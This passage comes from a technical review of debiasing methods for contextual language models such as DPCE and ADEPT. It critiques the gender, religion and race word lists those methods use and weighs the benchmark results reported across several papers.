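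Unlike ADEPT, DPCE penalises occupations that lean equally towards one gender. If both occupations move half a unit towards "uncle", to (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 2), they lean equally towards male, so ADEPT's score stays at zero, but DPCE's loss rises from 10 to 11. The lean accounts for only 1 of those 11 units, and the rest comes from the shared coordinate. That coordinate could account for even more of the loss in a real contextual model, where, as Ethayarajh found, nearly all vectors point in broadly the same direction. Much of what DPCE removes may then have little to do with gender.

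A model that satisfied DPCE perfectly would also satisfy ADEPT. If a neutral word is at right angles to every attribute word, it is also at right angles to the two prototypes, because they are averages of those words' vectors. The product (*m* − *f*)·*n* is then zero for every neutral word, and so is ADEPT's score. The example shows that a model can satisfy ADEPT without satisfying DPCE. In practice, training doesn't bring DPCE's loss to zero, and a model can lower that loss a lot by removing shared content while its gender lean stays the same.

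### The random-role control

Kaneko and Bollegala tested whether the loss would work with any words. They pooled the attribute and neutral words, drew both lists at random from the pool and trained again. "Aunt" could now be a neutral word and "nurse" an attribute word.

One of their tests used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, give the example of "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The man ate a bagel". Neither sentence settles the other, so the right answer is "neutral", as it is for every pair in the test. Net neutral is the average probability that the model gives to "neutral". Fraction neutral is the share of pairs for which "neutral" is the most probable answer, and the threshold score is the share for which its probability is at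 least 0.7. The results for BERT, in per cent, were:

| Version of BERT | Net neutral | Fraction neutral | Threshold score | Accuracy on ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.3 | 96.4 | 83.2 | 80.8 |
| Random roles | 85.8 | 96.4 | 87.0 | 80.5 |
| Real lists | 87.8 | 96.8 | 89.3 | 80.7 |

Random roles produced 3.5 of the 5.5 points gained in net neutral and 3.8 of the 6.1 points gained in the threshold score, a little over 60% of each gain. Kaneko and Bollegala nevertheless conclude that "it is essential to carefully select the target words".

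The gains are modest. Fraction neutral hardly changed, so BERT mostly became more confident in the right answer, which it already chose for 96% of pairs. A model that became more likely to answer "neutral" in general would also score better, but accuracy on ordinary inference stayed steady, which limits how large such a shift could have been.

These are also single figures without error bars. In *MABEL*, He, Xia and colleagues (2022) ran a version of the same test three times on the debiased BERT that Kaneko and Bollegala released. Net neutral rose from 79.9 to 85.8, a gain similar to the original, but the standard deviation was about 3 points for net neutral and 4 for the threshold score. The 2-point gap between random roles and real lists could easily be chance, and the 60% is a very rough estimate.

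The scoring method also matters. Kaneko et al. (2022) scored bias as the difference in fraction neutral between male and female sentences, and by that measure DPCE made BERT *more* biased.

### SEAT results on five models

Kaneko and Bollegala also ran the three SEAT gender tests on BERT and four other models. The table gives the average absolute effect over the three tests, with the number of significant effects in brackets.

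| Model | Original | Real lists | Random roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.68 (2) | 0.46 (2) | 0.51 (1) |
| RoBERTa | 1.19 (3) | 0.23 (1) | 0.73 (3) |
| ALBERT | 0.63 (2) | 0.12 (0) | 0.61 (2) |
| DistilBERT | 0.77 (2) | 0.73 (1) | 0.75 (2) |
| ELECTRA | 0.22 (1) | 0.19 (0) | 0.38 (2) |

On BERT, random roles did nearly as well as the real lists on average and left fewer significant effects. The real lists did better only on the career and family test, where they cut the effect from 1.04 to 0.68 while random roles raised it to 1.16. The researchers had tuned their settings on development data from that same test. On the mathematics and science tests, random roles left effects closer to zero.

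The results for the other four models favour the real lists, though only barely for DistilBERT. Its mathematics and science effects fell to −0.83 and −0.66, which is bias in the other direction. The significance counts seem to exclude such reversals, since no negative effect in the results is marked significant, not even one of −1.18, while a positive effect of 0.39 is.

The real lists had their clearest advantage on RoBERTa and ALBERT, but both models' average scores on five GLUE language-understanding tasks fell by about 12 points, from 80.6 to 68.7 and from 79.2 to 67.5. Random roles lowered the averages slightly more, to 66.5 and 66.7, and left much more of the bias in place. General damage to the models therefore can't fully explain why the associations disappeared with the real lists. This is the best evidence in the paper that the assignment of words matters.

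Even so, the control is weaker than it looks, because it shuffles the roles of carefully chosen words. An inner product is the same in either order, so pushing "aunt" away from "nurse" has much the same effect whichever is called the neutral word. If each word is equally likely to get either role, about half of all pairings between a gendered word and a neutral word remain after the shuffle, so it is not very surprising that the control achieves 60% of the benefit.

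The control supports keeping the two roles apart, but it doesn't test the quality of the lists. The researchers didn't try words from outside both lists, such as "river" and "Tuesday", to see whether any words would work. They also didn't compare a good list with a worse one, so the experiment doesn't show how carefully the words must be chosen.

### ADEPT's rerun of DPCE

*ADEPT* reports much worse results for DPCE than its inventors did. Yang and colleagues applied it to BERT-large and obtained the following scores:

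| Test | Original | DPCE | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT: career and family | 0.369 | 0.936 | 0 |
| SEAT: mathematics and arts | 0.418 | −0.812 | 0 |
| SEAT: science and arts | −0.259 | −0.938 | 0 |
| CrowS-Pairs: gender | 55.7 | 47.7 | 50 |
| StereoSet gender: language modelling score | 86.3 | 84.4 | 100 |
| StereoSet gender: stereotype score | 59.7 | 59.7 | 50 |
| StereoSet overall: language modelling score | 84.2 | 58.0 | 100 |
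| StereoSet overall: stereotype score | 58.2 | 51.5 | 50 |

All three SEAT effects grew in absolute size. The overall language modelling score fell to 58, where random guessing would score 50. The overall stereotype score of 51.5 may therefore be due more to guessing than to fairness. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) also points out this danger.

In Yang and colleagues' t-SNE plot of the DPCE model, the gendered words and the neutral words split into two separate groups. The difference between "uncle" and "aunt" becomes negligible compared with their distance from the neutral words, and the researchers suggest that this may be why the model loses language ability.

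As with ADEPT's plots, t-SNE can't establish such distances. DPCE's loss does push attribute words and neutral words apart, but only by a limited amount. When an attribute word *a* and a neutral word *n* are at right angles, the squared distance between them is ‖*a*‖² + ‖*n*‖². If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine was initially 0.5, the distance grows from 1 to about 1.41. That increase would hardly make the distance between "uncle" and "aunt" negligible.

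The StereoSet scores better fit another explanation, which is that DPCE's second term directly protects only sentences with gendered words. One would then expect the damage in sentences about a nationality or a religion. The language modelling score fell by only 2 points on the gender items, which contain words such as "groom" and "stepmother", but by 26 points overall. Extending the term to ordinary sentences would test this explanation.

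The rerun may also have been unfair to DPCE. Yang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, ADEPT, and they ran DPCE with the settings that Kaneko and Bollegala had chosen for smaller models. They stopped ADEPT's training early for the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet tests but don't mention doing so for DPCE.

Other reruns found less damage. With the released BERT-base model, He et al. measured a small rise in the language modelling score on StereoSet's gender items, from 84.2 to 85.4. The stereotype score improved from 60.3 to 59.4, while the CrowS-Pairs score got slightly worse. These results don't contradict the collapse reported in *ADEPT*, because that collapse hardly affected the gender items either.

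In *Unlearning Bias in Language Models by Partitioning Gradients*, Yu, Jeoung and colleagues (2023) tested DPCE on all of StereoSet's categories. The language modelling score fell from 87.3 to 78.5 on BERT-base but rose from 91.7 to 93.0 on RoBERTa, and the stereotype score got worse on both. Two members of the team had also worked on ADEPT, and like the ADEPT team and He and colleagues, they were comparing DPCE with their own method. DPCE does seem to reduce BERT's general ability, but a fall to 58 looks like an extreme case.

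GLUE scores may not fully show the performance lost to debiasing. Kaneko and Bollegala's average for BERT fell only from 75.8 to 74.9, which they took as evidence that DPCE preserves useful information. On a fuller set of GLUE tasks, He and colleagues found a larger drop, from 81.8 to 79.4. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) examines test items that contain female, male or stereotypical words, which debiasing should affect most, and finds that the usual benchmarks consistently understate the effect of debiasing.

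Yu and colleagues also found that DPCE took much longer to train than their own method. They suspect this is because DPCE depends on good average vectors for the attribute words.

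## Gender word pairs: what the list measures besides gender

Yang and colleagues took ADEPT's gender pairs from earlier work, as many researchers in this field do. Ideally, the two words in a pair differ only in gender. If they also differ in age, politeness or marital status, those differences can affect the prototypes, and the score then measures them as gender bias.

### Where the pairs come from

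*ADEPT* credits its pairs to "Zhao et al. (2018)", which could mean either of two papers by overlapping teams. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) is about software that identifies which words in a text refer to the same person. The usual training text for such software mentions far more men than women, so the researchers added a copy with the genders swapped. To choose the words to swap, they asked crowd workers to rewrite phrases for the opposite gender. *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018) is about static embeddings. It distinguishes pairs that differ in gender by definition, such as waiter/waitress, from stereotyped pairs, such as doctor/nurse.

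Xie and Lukasiewicz print a list of 56 pairs that they credit to the coreference paper. Some are close to perfect, but others differ in more than gender:

| Pair | Differences besides gender |
|---|---|
| uncle/aunt, son/daughter, grandson/granddaughter | Few |
| guy/girl | "Girl" often means a child, while "guy" usually means an adult |
| dude/chick | "Chick" is often demeaning, and it also means a young bird |
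| sir/miss | "Miss" suggests a young or unmarried woman, and it is also a verb |
| mr./mrs. | "Mrs." usually indicates that a woman is married |
| lord/lady | "Lord" can mean God, while "lady" can mean any woman |
| him/her, his/her | "Her" does the work of both "him" and "his" |
| male/female | Both are often adjectives, and both apply to animals |

These mismatches do little harm when the aim is to swap genders in a sentence. "That guy at the bar" becomes "that girl at the bar", which reads naturally. The mismatches matter more when the words are used to define how a model represents men and women.

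The list is now used far from its original purpose. Xie and Lukasiewicz took it from *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the same list from a 2023 paper by Reusens and colleagues and uses it on a multilingual model with eight billion parameters. The paper also includes French, German and Dutch versions. The French one still contains the English words "brother" and "sister", and it pairs "fille", which means both girl and daughter, with three different male words. The German one includes words for cooks, teachers and lawyers, because German has separate words for men and women in these jobs.

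ADEPT probably used a different, longer list. Yang and colleagues cite the embeddings paper and give waiter/waitress as an example, which is not among the 56 pairs. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) print part of a longer list that they attribute to the embeddings paper, including bachelor/spinster, brideprice/dowry, andropause/menopause and governors/governesses. The last pair builds an occupational stereotype into the definition of the two groups, because a governor runs a state and a governess teaches a family's children.

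### When the main difference is age

In *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification*, Sedoc and Ungar (2019) examined what such lists capture in the contextual models BERT and ELMo. In these models, even a two-word list yields many vectors. Sedoc and Ungar pooled the vectors for each list and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the vectors varied most.

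For man/woman in ELMo, the main direction was gender, and the two words separated cleanly. With boy/girl added, the main direction separated adults from children. With Mary/John added to man/woman instead, it separated names from common nouns. In either case, a debiasing method that removed the main direction would erase much of what the model represents about age or names, and could leave gender largely intact.

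A simplified example shows why this happens and how an average can avoid it. Suppose each vector has two coordinates, the first for gender and the second for age. "Man" is at (1, 2), "woman" at (−1, 2), "boy" at (1, −2) and "girl" at (−1, −2). The variance is 4 along the age axis and 1 along the gender axis, so the first principal component is age. But the average of "man" and "boy" is (1, 0), and the average of "woman" and "girl" is (−1, 0). Each group has one adult and one child, so age cancels and the averages differ only in gender. Adding Mary/John would put one name in each group, so the effect of being a name would cancel in the same way.

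This failure comes from pooling all the words before looking for a main direction, so it doesn't affect every use of principal components. Bolukbasi and colleagues first subtracted one word from the other in each pair. In the example, man − woman and boy − girl are both (2, 0), so their method would find gender.

An average does go wrong when the pairs are mismatched. If we add guy/girl to the example, with "guy" at the same point as "man", the male list has two adults and one child, while the female list has one adult and "girl" twice. This moves the male prototype to (1, 2/3) and the female one to (−1, −2/3). Suppose the neutral words are "pension" at (0, 1) and "homework" at (0, −1), neither of which leans towards a gender. With the original four words, ADEPT's bias score is zero. With guy/girl included and *ρ* = 1, it rises to 0.26 bits, more than twice the score for "engineer" and "nurse"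 in the earlier worked example. Training would then push the model to stop associating homework with children.

More generally, suppose each pair *k* differs by a shared gender vector *g* plus an extra difference *d*<sub>k</sub> of its own. If all *K* pairs count equally, the prototypes differ by

$$m-f=g+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}d_k$$

Differences other than gender mostly cancel in a long list if they point in unrelated directions, but not if they point the same way, however many pairs there are. In both guy/girl and sir/miss, the female word suggests a younger person than the male word, so the age differences reinforce each other. Only a few of the 56 pairs have this problem, so the effect should be much smaller than in the example unless those words supply a large share of the sentences.

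The failure of male/female is harder to attribute to a single cause. Sedoc and Ungar found the two main directions for this pair in ELMo, but "man" and "woman" did not separate along them. They did separate along the directions for John/Mary. The researchers' explanation is that people seldom use "male" and "female" to refer to people, and instead use them for animals, as in "the male parrot", or to mark an exception to a stereotype, as in "the male model". If that is right, the problem lies in the words as well as the method, and averaging the words' vectors wouldn't help. Adding more pairs to the list would only reduce this pair's influence.

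### Separate sublists

Sedoc and Ungar's remedy is to split a mixed list into sublists of similar words, such as pronouns, professions and names, and to process each sublist separately before combining the results. They do this with conceptors, which are matrices that describe the directions in which a set of vectors varies. If *R* is the covariance matrix of a list's vectors, its conceptor is

$$C=R\,(R+\alpha^{-2}I)^{-1}$$

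where *I* is the identity matrix and *α* sets the strength. Multiplying a model's vectors by *I* − *C* debiases them. It shrinks a direction with variance *σ* to 1/(1 + *α*²*σ*) of its former length, so the directions in which the list varies most shrink most. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, by contrast, removes a direction completely.

Conceptors can be combined with an operation that works like a logical "or". Substituting the formula for *C* into Sedoc and Ungar's definition of this operation gives a simple result for two sublists with covariance matrices *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub>:

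$$I-(C_1\lor C_2)=\left(I+\alpha^2(R_1+R_2)\right)^{-1}$$

Combining the conceptors therefore amounts to adding the covariance matrices. If the researcher first subtracts each sublist's average from its vectors, each matrix describes only the variation within its own sublist, so the sum leaves out the differences between sublists.

In the example with *α* = 1, the pooled list of "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" has a variance of 1 for gender and 4 for age. The conceptor therefore shrinks gender, its intended target, to a half of its original size, but shrinks age to a fifth. If the list is split into man/woman and boy/girl, each sublist has a variance of 1 for gender and 0 for age. The combined conceptor then shrinks gender to a third and leaves age unchanged.

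This approach also stops a long list of names from outweighing a short list of pronouns, because each covariance matrix is an average over its own sublist. A prototype method could do the same by averaging within each sublist first and then across the sublists. That would balance the sublists, but it wouldn't fix guy/girl, where the mismatch is within the pair.

Sedoc and Ungar support their remedy with plots of BERT's vectors for "career", "business", "family" and "children" before and after debiasing. They give no bias scores, so the plots show that the choice of list matters but not how much bias each choice removes.

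### How much individual pairs disagree

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, measured the differences between pairs. They used each of the ten pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on its own to classify 320 professions as leaning male or female in the Google News embedding. They did this with four bias measures, two of which become identical when there is only one pair.

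Whether a profession leans male or female often depends on which of the ten word pairs is used. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement among the pairs with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.29 to 0.45, depending on the bias measure. Only about a quarter of professions had the same direction for all ten pairs on the better measures, and fewer than 15% did on the worst. By one measure, "surgeon" leaned male with she/he and female with woman/man.

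The researchers also tried words with a known gender (13 pairs of animal names, such as hen/rooster) and words for traits that a 1974 psychological inventory classed as desirable in men or in women, such as "assertive" and "compassionate". In a third test, they compared each pair with its capitalised form, such as Gal/Guy. The table gives kappa for some of the pairs on the measure closest to Bolukbasi and colleagues' direct bias.

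| Pair | Animals | Traits | Capitalised form, on professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| she/he | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| woman/man | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| mother/father | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| girl/boy | 0.54 | −0.08 | 0.49 |
| gal/guy | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| female/male | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.38 |

The animal test is the fairest of the three because a hen is female by definition. On the trait test, an embedding could score badly just because it doesn't reflect the stereotypes of 1974. With 26 animal words, a kappa of 0.54 means 20 correct answers and 0.08 means 14, about what guessing would give. Some of the errors are understandable, since "lion" and "dog" often refer to animals of either sex.

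Female/male did worst on the animals, even though Sedoc and Ungar expect people to use those words for animals, so their explanation may be incomplete. The result still shows that the pair can fail even when the measure doesn't use principal components. The measure in the table multiplies a word's vector by the difference between the vectors of the two gendered words, and ADEPT's score depends on the same kind of product, (*m* − *f*)·*n*.

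ADEPT averages over many pairs, however, which should make it steadier than any single pair. Zhang and colleagues report that the difference vectors of the ten pairs have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, equivalent to an angle of 60 degrees. If all the differences had the same length and every two of them had exactly that cosine, the averages of two separate ten-pair lists would have a cosine of

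$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5/10}\approx 0.91$$

That is an angle of about 25 degrees, so two researchers with different ten-pair lists should agree much more often than two researchers with one pair each. Their results would still share any error common to all the pairs. An embedding trained on different text could also have a different average cosine.

### How researchers choose their lists

Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias, covering gender, race, class and other subjects. They also recorded how each paper chose its words, where they could find out. Some papers used more than one method. Seven reused lists from earlier bias research, seven extracted words from a corpus, six borrowed lists from social science, and five chose words by hand. Three adapted dictionaries or similar resources, two used crowd workers, and two used population data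 such as a census.

Reusing a list makes results easier to compare, but it also preserves mistakes. One crowd-checked list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum". Anyone who used it to test whether a model associates women with housework would find an association that came from the list. Antoniak and Mimno found that papers often gave no reason for their choices, and in one case they couldn't find the full list.

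To measure the effect of these choices, they trained static embeddings on three collections of English text: *New York Times* articles from spring 2016, Wikipedia articles, and Goodreads book reviews, which they split into reviews of romance books and reviews of history or biography books. They trained on 20 random resamples of each dataset to see how much the results varied by chance.

The first test measured how close each of six lists of female words lay to a set of unpleasant words. The results were similar across lists in the romance reviews but varied widely in the history and biography reviews, so a scholar asking which genre portrays women more negatively could reach different conclusions with different lists. One of the six is a poor test of this because it contains stereotyped jobs such as "nanny" and "hairdresser" instead of words that are female by definition. The other five are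 all lists a researcher might reasonably pick.

A second comparison is more relevant to prototypes. Antoniak and Mimno drew a line between the averages of two opposing lists, ranked the whole vocabulary along it and measured how far apart the two lists' words fell in the ranking. They call this measure coherence, and its maximum is 1. On Wikipedia text, eight male and eight female words, mostly family terms and pronouns, from the 2017 version of the WEAT paper by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan scored 0.909. Although it is longer, the list from the embeddings paper, which includes "sororal", "witches" and "countrywoman", scored only 0.375. Rare words may be part of the reason, since their vectors are unreliable when the corpus is small.

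In the third test, Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the partners in Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs, so that "herself" might go with "man" and "woman" with "his". With the original pairs, one principal component dominated. In the *New York Times* text, it had words like "herself" and "pregnant" at one end and "himself" and "baseball" at the other. With shuffled pairs, no single component dominated, and "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" all fell at one end of the first component. But careful pairing did not always help. For words about wealth and poverty, the shuffled pairs produced a component that explained more of the variation than the original one, and for lists of names, shuffling made no significant difference.

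The average of a list is the same in any order, so shuffling the partners in ADEPT's word pairs would leave both prototypes unchanged if the sentences stayed the same. Pairing still matters for choosing the words, because it ensures that if "boy" is on one list, "girl" is on the other.

Van der Togt, Rosati and two colleagues at the University of Amsterdam repeated the work without the original code in *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022). They confirmed that both the choice of words and their pairing change the measured bias. After shuffling the pairs, they found "she" and "his" at the same end of the main component.

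Another result replicated only in part. Antoniak and Mimno had found that the more similar two lists were, the less of the variation the main component explained, with a correlation of −0.67 on Wikipedia text. Van der Togt and colleagues found the same tendency there and in the *New York Times*, but in both sets of Goodreads reviews it was almost absent or slightly reversed. Coherence, which they also computed, did fall with similarity in every dataset. They couldn't reproduce the original vocabulary sizes (for Wikipedia, they counted 228,318 distinct words where the original paper reports 546,828), but the main findings still held.

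*Bad Seeds* and its reproduction test only static embeddings, not contextual models like BERT. Antoniak and Mimno expect their conclusions to extend to contextual embeddings, and Sedoc and Ungar's plots are consistent with that.

### People outside the two lists

Every list discussed so far has two genders, which leaves out non-binary people. Some also misdescribe transgender people. The longer list in *Bad Seeds*, for example, defines gender partly by anatomy, because its female and male words include menopause and body parts. Antoniak and Mimno warn that such simplifications can entrench the categories they rely on.

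Yang and colleagues write that gender need not be binary and that they used two genders to follow earlier studies. They accept that this could harm people outside those two genders, but say that all parts of ADEPT extend to any number of groups.

The reply is correct about the mathematics, since a third gender would only add two more divergences to ADEPT's loss. But a score of zero would then require all the neutral words to share one position along the line from non-binary to male, as well as one along the line from female to male. Training on men and women alone does not impose the first requirement, so a model could score zero while its vectors for non-binary people remained much closer to "patient" than to "engineer".

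Finding the words is much harder. ADEPT needs a counterpart for each male and female word, and the obvious candidates are "parent" for father/mother, "sibling" for brother/sister and "they" for he/she. "Parent" and "sibling" also fit men and women, and in ordinary text mostly refer to people whose gender the writer hasn't specified. "They" usually refers to several people or things, so much of the difference between "he" and "they" would be the difference between singular and plural. Matching the pairs wouldn't cancel that difference, because the plural word would always be on the same side.

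More specific words avoid that ambiguity. "Mx." is a counterpart to "Mr." and "Ms.", and "xe" to "he" and "she". But both are rare, and ADEPT's final settings drop any word that appears in fewer than 30 of the collected sentences. "Non-binary" is more common, but writers often use it when gender is the subject, whereas "uncle" and "aunt" appear in stories about almost anything. A prototype built from sentences about gender might lie close to words about politics and identity because of the topic, and that closeness would be scored as bias.

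## Religion: choosing the groups and the words that stand for them

Researchers who measure gender bias usually compare two groups. Religion has no such convention, so whoever makes the word lists must choose which religions to compare and which words stand for each. For ADEPT's religion experiment, Yang and colleagues took both the religions and the words from six sets of three words that Liang, Li and colleagues published in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (2020).

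### Six triplets for three religions

Liang and colleagues wanted to find the directions in which a model's sentence vectors vary with religion. They took ordinary sentences that contained a word such as "Jewish" and made copies with "Christian" and "Muslim" in its place. The copies differ only in religion if the three words mean the same thing in every other respect, which is the rule they set for their lists. The six triplets follow it to varying degrees:

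| Jewish | Christian | Muslim | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| judaism | christianity | islam | Good, since each word names a religion |
| jews | christians | muslims | Fairly good, but "Jews" also names a people, many of whom are not religious |
| jewish | christian | muslim | "Jewish" is only an adjective, while the others are also nouns; "Christian" is also a first name |
| synagogue | church | mosque | "Church" often means an institution and not a building |
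| torah | bible | quran | The Torah, in its narrow sense, is the first five books of the Bible; a "bible" can be any authoritative handbook |
| rabbi | priest | imam | Many Protestant churches have ministers instead of priests, and Hinduism has priests too |

In four of the six triplets, the Christian word has wider uses than the other two. People write about the separation of church and state, a cook's bible, a priest of Apollo and Christian Dior. A Christian prototype includes such sentences in its average, whereas "synagogue" and "mosque" are seldom used outside their religions. These mismatches all bias the comparison in the same direction, so adding more words of the same kind wouldn't remove the problem, just as it wouldn't for the gender pairs. This may partly explain why Christian words lay closest to the neutral words in ADEPT's plot.

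Some of the mismatches are specific to English. The German version that Peng and colleagues print has separate triplets for the adjectives ("jüdisch", "christlich", "muslimisch") and the nouns ("jude", "christ", "muslim"). It also replaces "priest" with "pfarrer", which both Catholics and Protestants use for parish clergy. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) uses nearly the same triplets in English but fixes the grammar by putting "jew" instead of "jewish" beside "christian" and "muslim".

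Lists without a matching rule can be much worse. *WordBias* (2021), which presents a visual tool for exploring bias in word embeddings, gives 18 words for Islam and 15 for Christianity. The words for Islam include titles of rulers ("emir", "sultan") and clothing ("turban", "veil"), while those for Christianity include beliefs ("salvation", "resurrection"). Any difference between the two averages would partly reflect the difference between politics or dress and theology. Many Sikhs also wear turbans, so "turban" isn't specific to Muslims.

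Liang and colleagues' evidence for the religion triplets is thin. They report only mean average cosine similarity (MAC), which averages the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between religion words and stereotype words. It runs from 0 to 2, and they count 1 as unbiased. Debiasing moved BERT's score from 0.035 to 0.379. The first score implies an average cosine of 0.965, which probably reflects the tendency of contextual vectors to point the same way more than anything about religion.

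MAC also doesn't compare the religions with one another. Suppose the Muslim words had a cosine of 0.5 with "violent" and the Christian words had −0.5. Their distances would be 0.5 and 1.5, which average to 1, the ideal score. So the improvement doesn't show that BERT treats the three religions more equally.

### The groups that the triplets leave out

The triplets omit Hindus, who number more than a billion, as well as Buddhists, Sikhs, people with no religion and others. The choice of Christians, Jews and Muslims predates Liang and colleagues' paper. *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (2019) drew its words from published studies of these three groups. *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness* (2020) extended that paper's matched sets by hand to eleven, still covering the same three religions.

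The matching rule may partly explain why researchers keep this selection. Judaism, Christianity and Islam each have a central scripture, a common word for the place of worship and a familiar title for clergy. Three of the six triplets would extend easily to Hindus and Buddhists, because English has "Hindu", "Hindus" and "Hinduism", and "Buddhist", "Buddhists" and "Buddhism". The triplets for scripture, place of worship and clergy would be harder to extend. Neither religion has a single book as central as the Quran is to Islam. Both use the word "temple", which some Jewish congregations also use and which can also mean the side of the head. For people without a religion, the words "atheist" and "atheism" are available, but there is no matching scripture or clergy, and many people with no religion don't call themselves atheists.

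A strict matching rule therefore favours groups whose institutions resemble each other. A list maker who wants to include more religions can drop the triplets for buildings, books and clergy and keep those that name the religion and its members, which are the best matched of the six.

### The race list

A similar set of six triplets for race is in worse condition. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) credits its gender and religion lists to earlier papers but gives no source for this one. Sorted by group, its words are:

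| Group | Words for people | Place names |
|---|---|---|
| Black | "black" (twice), "african" | "africa" (three times) |
| White | "caucasian" (twice), "white" | "america" (twice), "europe" |
| Asian | "asian" (three times) | "asia" (twice), "china" |

The paper doesn't label the three groups, but the order of the words in each triplet implies them. The list mixes colours, continents, a country and terms for people. Half of the triplets consist of place names. The words "america" and "europe" stand in the column for white people, although millions of Black and Asian people live in both places. A debiasing method that used this list would treat the difference between Africa and America as a difference between races, and might remove facts about trade or climate along with prejudice.

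"Black" and "white" are also a problem because they usually describe things other than people. *Sense Embeddings are also Biased* (2022) gives the examples "Black people are friendly" and "The black dress is elegant", and tests the racial meaning and the colour separately. BERT produces different vectors for "black" in these two sentences, so a researcher could sort the sentences by meaning before averaging. Otherwise, the prototype would mix the racial meaning with the colour.

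Using a phrase such as "black man" instead of "black" makes clear that the word refers to race, but it also selects sentences in which the writer had a reason to mention race. For *The Pile* (2021), a large collection of text for training language models, researchers counted which words appeared near phrases such as "black man" and "white woman", because "black" and "white" alone often don't indicate race. The four words most distinctive of "black" were "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary". The researchers suspected that these phrases occur in particular settings, such as news reports that describe a suspect as an "asian man".

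Despite these faults, later papers have reused the list. In 2023, Xie and Lukasiewicz reprinted it and *A Bayesian approach* used five of its six triplets. Peng and colleagues reprinted it with translations in August 2025. The German translation replaces "black" and "white" with words for "dark-skinned" and "light-skinned", which at least describe people. But it has eleven words as printed, so it no longer divides into triplets. The Dutch translation includes "afrikaans", which means "African" but is also the name of a language.

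### ADEPT's religion run

ADEPT collects 5,972 sentences for each of the three religions, far fewer than the 44,683 for each gender, from news commentary and a collection of books. It has 73,438 sentences for the neutral words. If all six words for a religion contributed, each had about 1,000 sentences on average.

The paper's evidence on religion is a pair of t-SNE plots of the words before and after debiasing. Each point is the average of a word's last-layer vectors from 30 sentences. In the original model, the words for each religion form their own cluster, and "terrorist" lies beside the Islam words. No other neutral word is as close to any religion's words. The paper calls this an undesirable association for "Islamists", a term for a political movement, though the intended word is evidently "Muslims". After training, "torah", "bible" and "quran" are closer together, and "terrorist" is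 almost equally close to each religion's words.

This result is striking if it reflects the vectors themselves, but t-SNE plots don't reliably preserve distances. Yang and colleagues could have settled the matter by reporting a few numbers, such as the distances from "terrorist" to the three prototypes before and after training. They could also have reported the bias term in ADEPT's loss, which they had to compute during training anyway.

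Even exact distances for these words wouldn't show whether the change extends to related prejudices. "Terrorist" appears in the plot as a neutral word, so the training probably acted on it directly. Separating it from the Islam words wouldn't necessarily separate "extremist" or "bomber" from them. Testing words from outside the training list would show whether it did.

The paper reports no separate benchmark score for religion, although suitable tests existed. CrowS-Pairs covers religion, and Xie and Lukasiewicz count 623 religion examples in StereoSet's single-sentence test. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* uses four SEAT tests for religion, which compare how close Christian words and Muslim or Jewish words are to pleasant and unpleasant words.

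The SEAT tests would have been a weak check on ADEPT, however, because they reuse most of the words in the triplets. Five of the six Christian words, five of the six Jewish ones and four of the six Muslim ones are the same. Two of the tests also include "heaven", "miracle" and "paradise" among their pleasant words, so they partly measure how religious a word is. None of the four tests compares Jewish words with Muslim ones, so a model could pass them all while strongly favouring one of these groups over the other.

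### How the number of groups affects the score

ADEPT compares every pair of groups. With *d* groups, the number of comparisons is

$$\binom{d}{2}=\frac{d(d-1)}{2}$$

Going from three religions to five raises the number of pairs of groups from three to ten. The extra pairs take little computation, because each group's distances to the neutral words need computing only once. The main work in adding a religion to ADEPT is finding its words and enough sentences.

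Adding groups changes the score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model treats every religion alike except Islam, and each comparison with Islam has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.1 bits:

| Religions | Comparisons | Comparisons with Islam | Total score | Average per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.040 |

The total doubles and the average falls by 40%, though the model treats Muslims as before. A researcher who reported only the average could make a model look fairer by adding religions that it treats alike. Reporting each comparison separately avoids this.

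The total also affects training, because ADEPT balances it against the representation term with a fixed weight, *λ*. Adding groups therefore tends to give debiasing more influence over the result unless the researcher adjusts *λ*.

As religions are added, the number of equalities required for a perfect score grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. If the Jewish distribution over the neutral words equals the Christian one, and the Christian one equals the Muslim one, then the Jewish and Muslim distributions are also equal. A perfect score therefore requires two equalities for three religions and four for five.

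Adding religions takes more work with methods that handle one pair at a time. *GRADIEND* (2025) trains a separate model for each pair, so five religions would require ten models. Its results for three religions give little reason to train that many. BERT's stereotype score, for which 50 is ideal, went from 52.8 to 56.1 with the Christian/Jewish version, 54.0 with Christian/Muslim and 51.9 with Jewish/Muslim. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.7 points. The average SEAT effect rose slightly in all three versions, again within the margin of error.

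### Lists built for the EU AI Act

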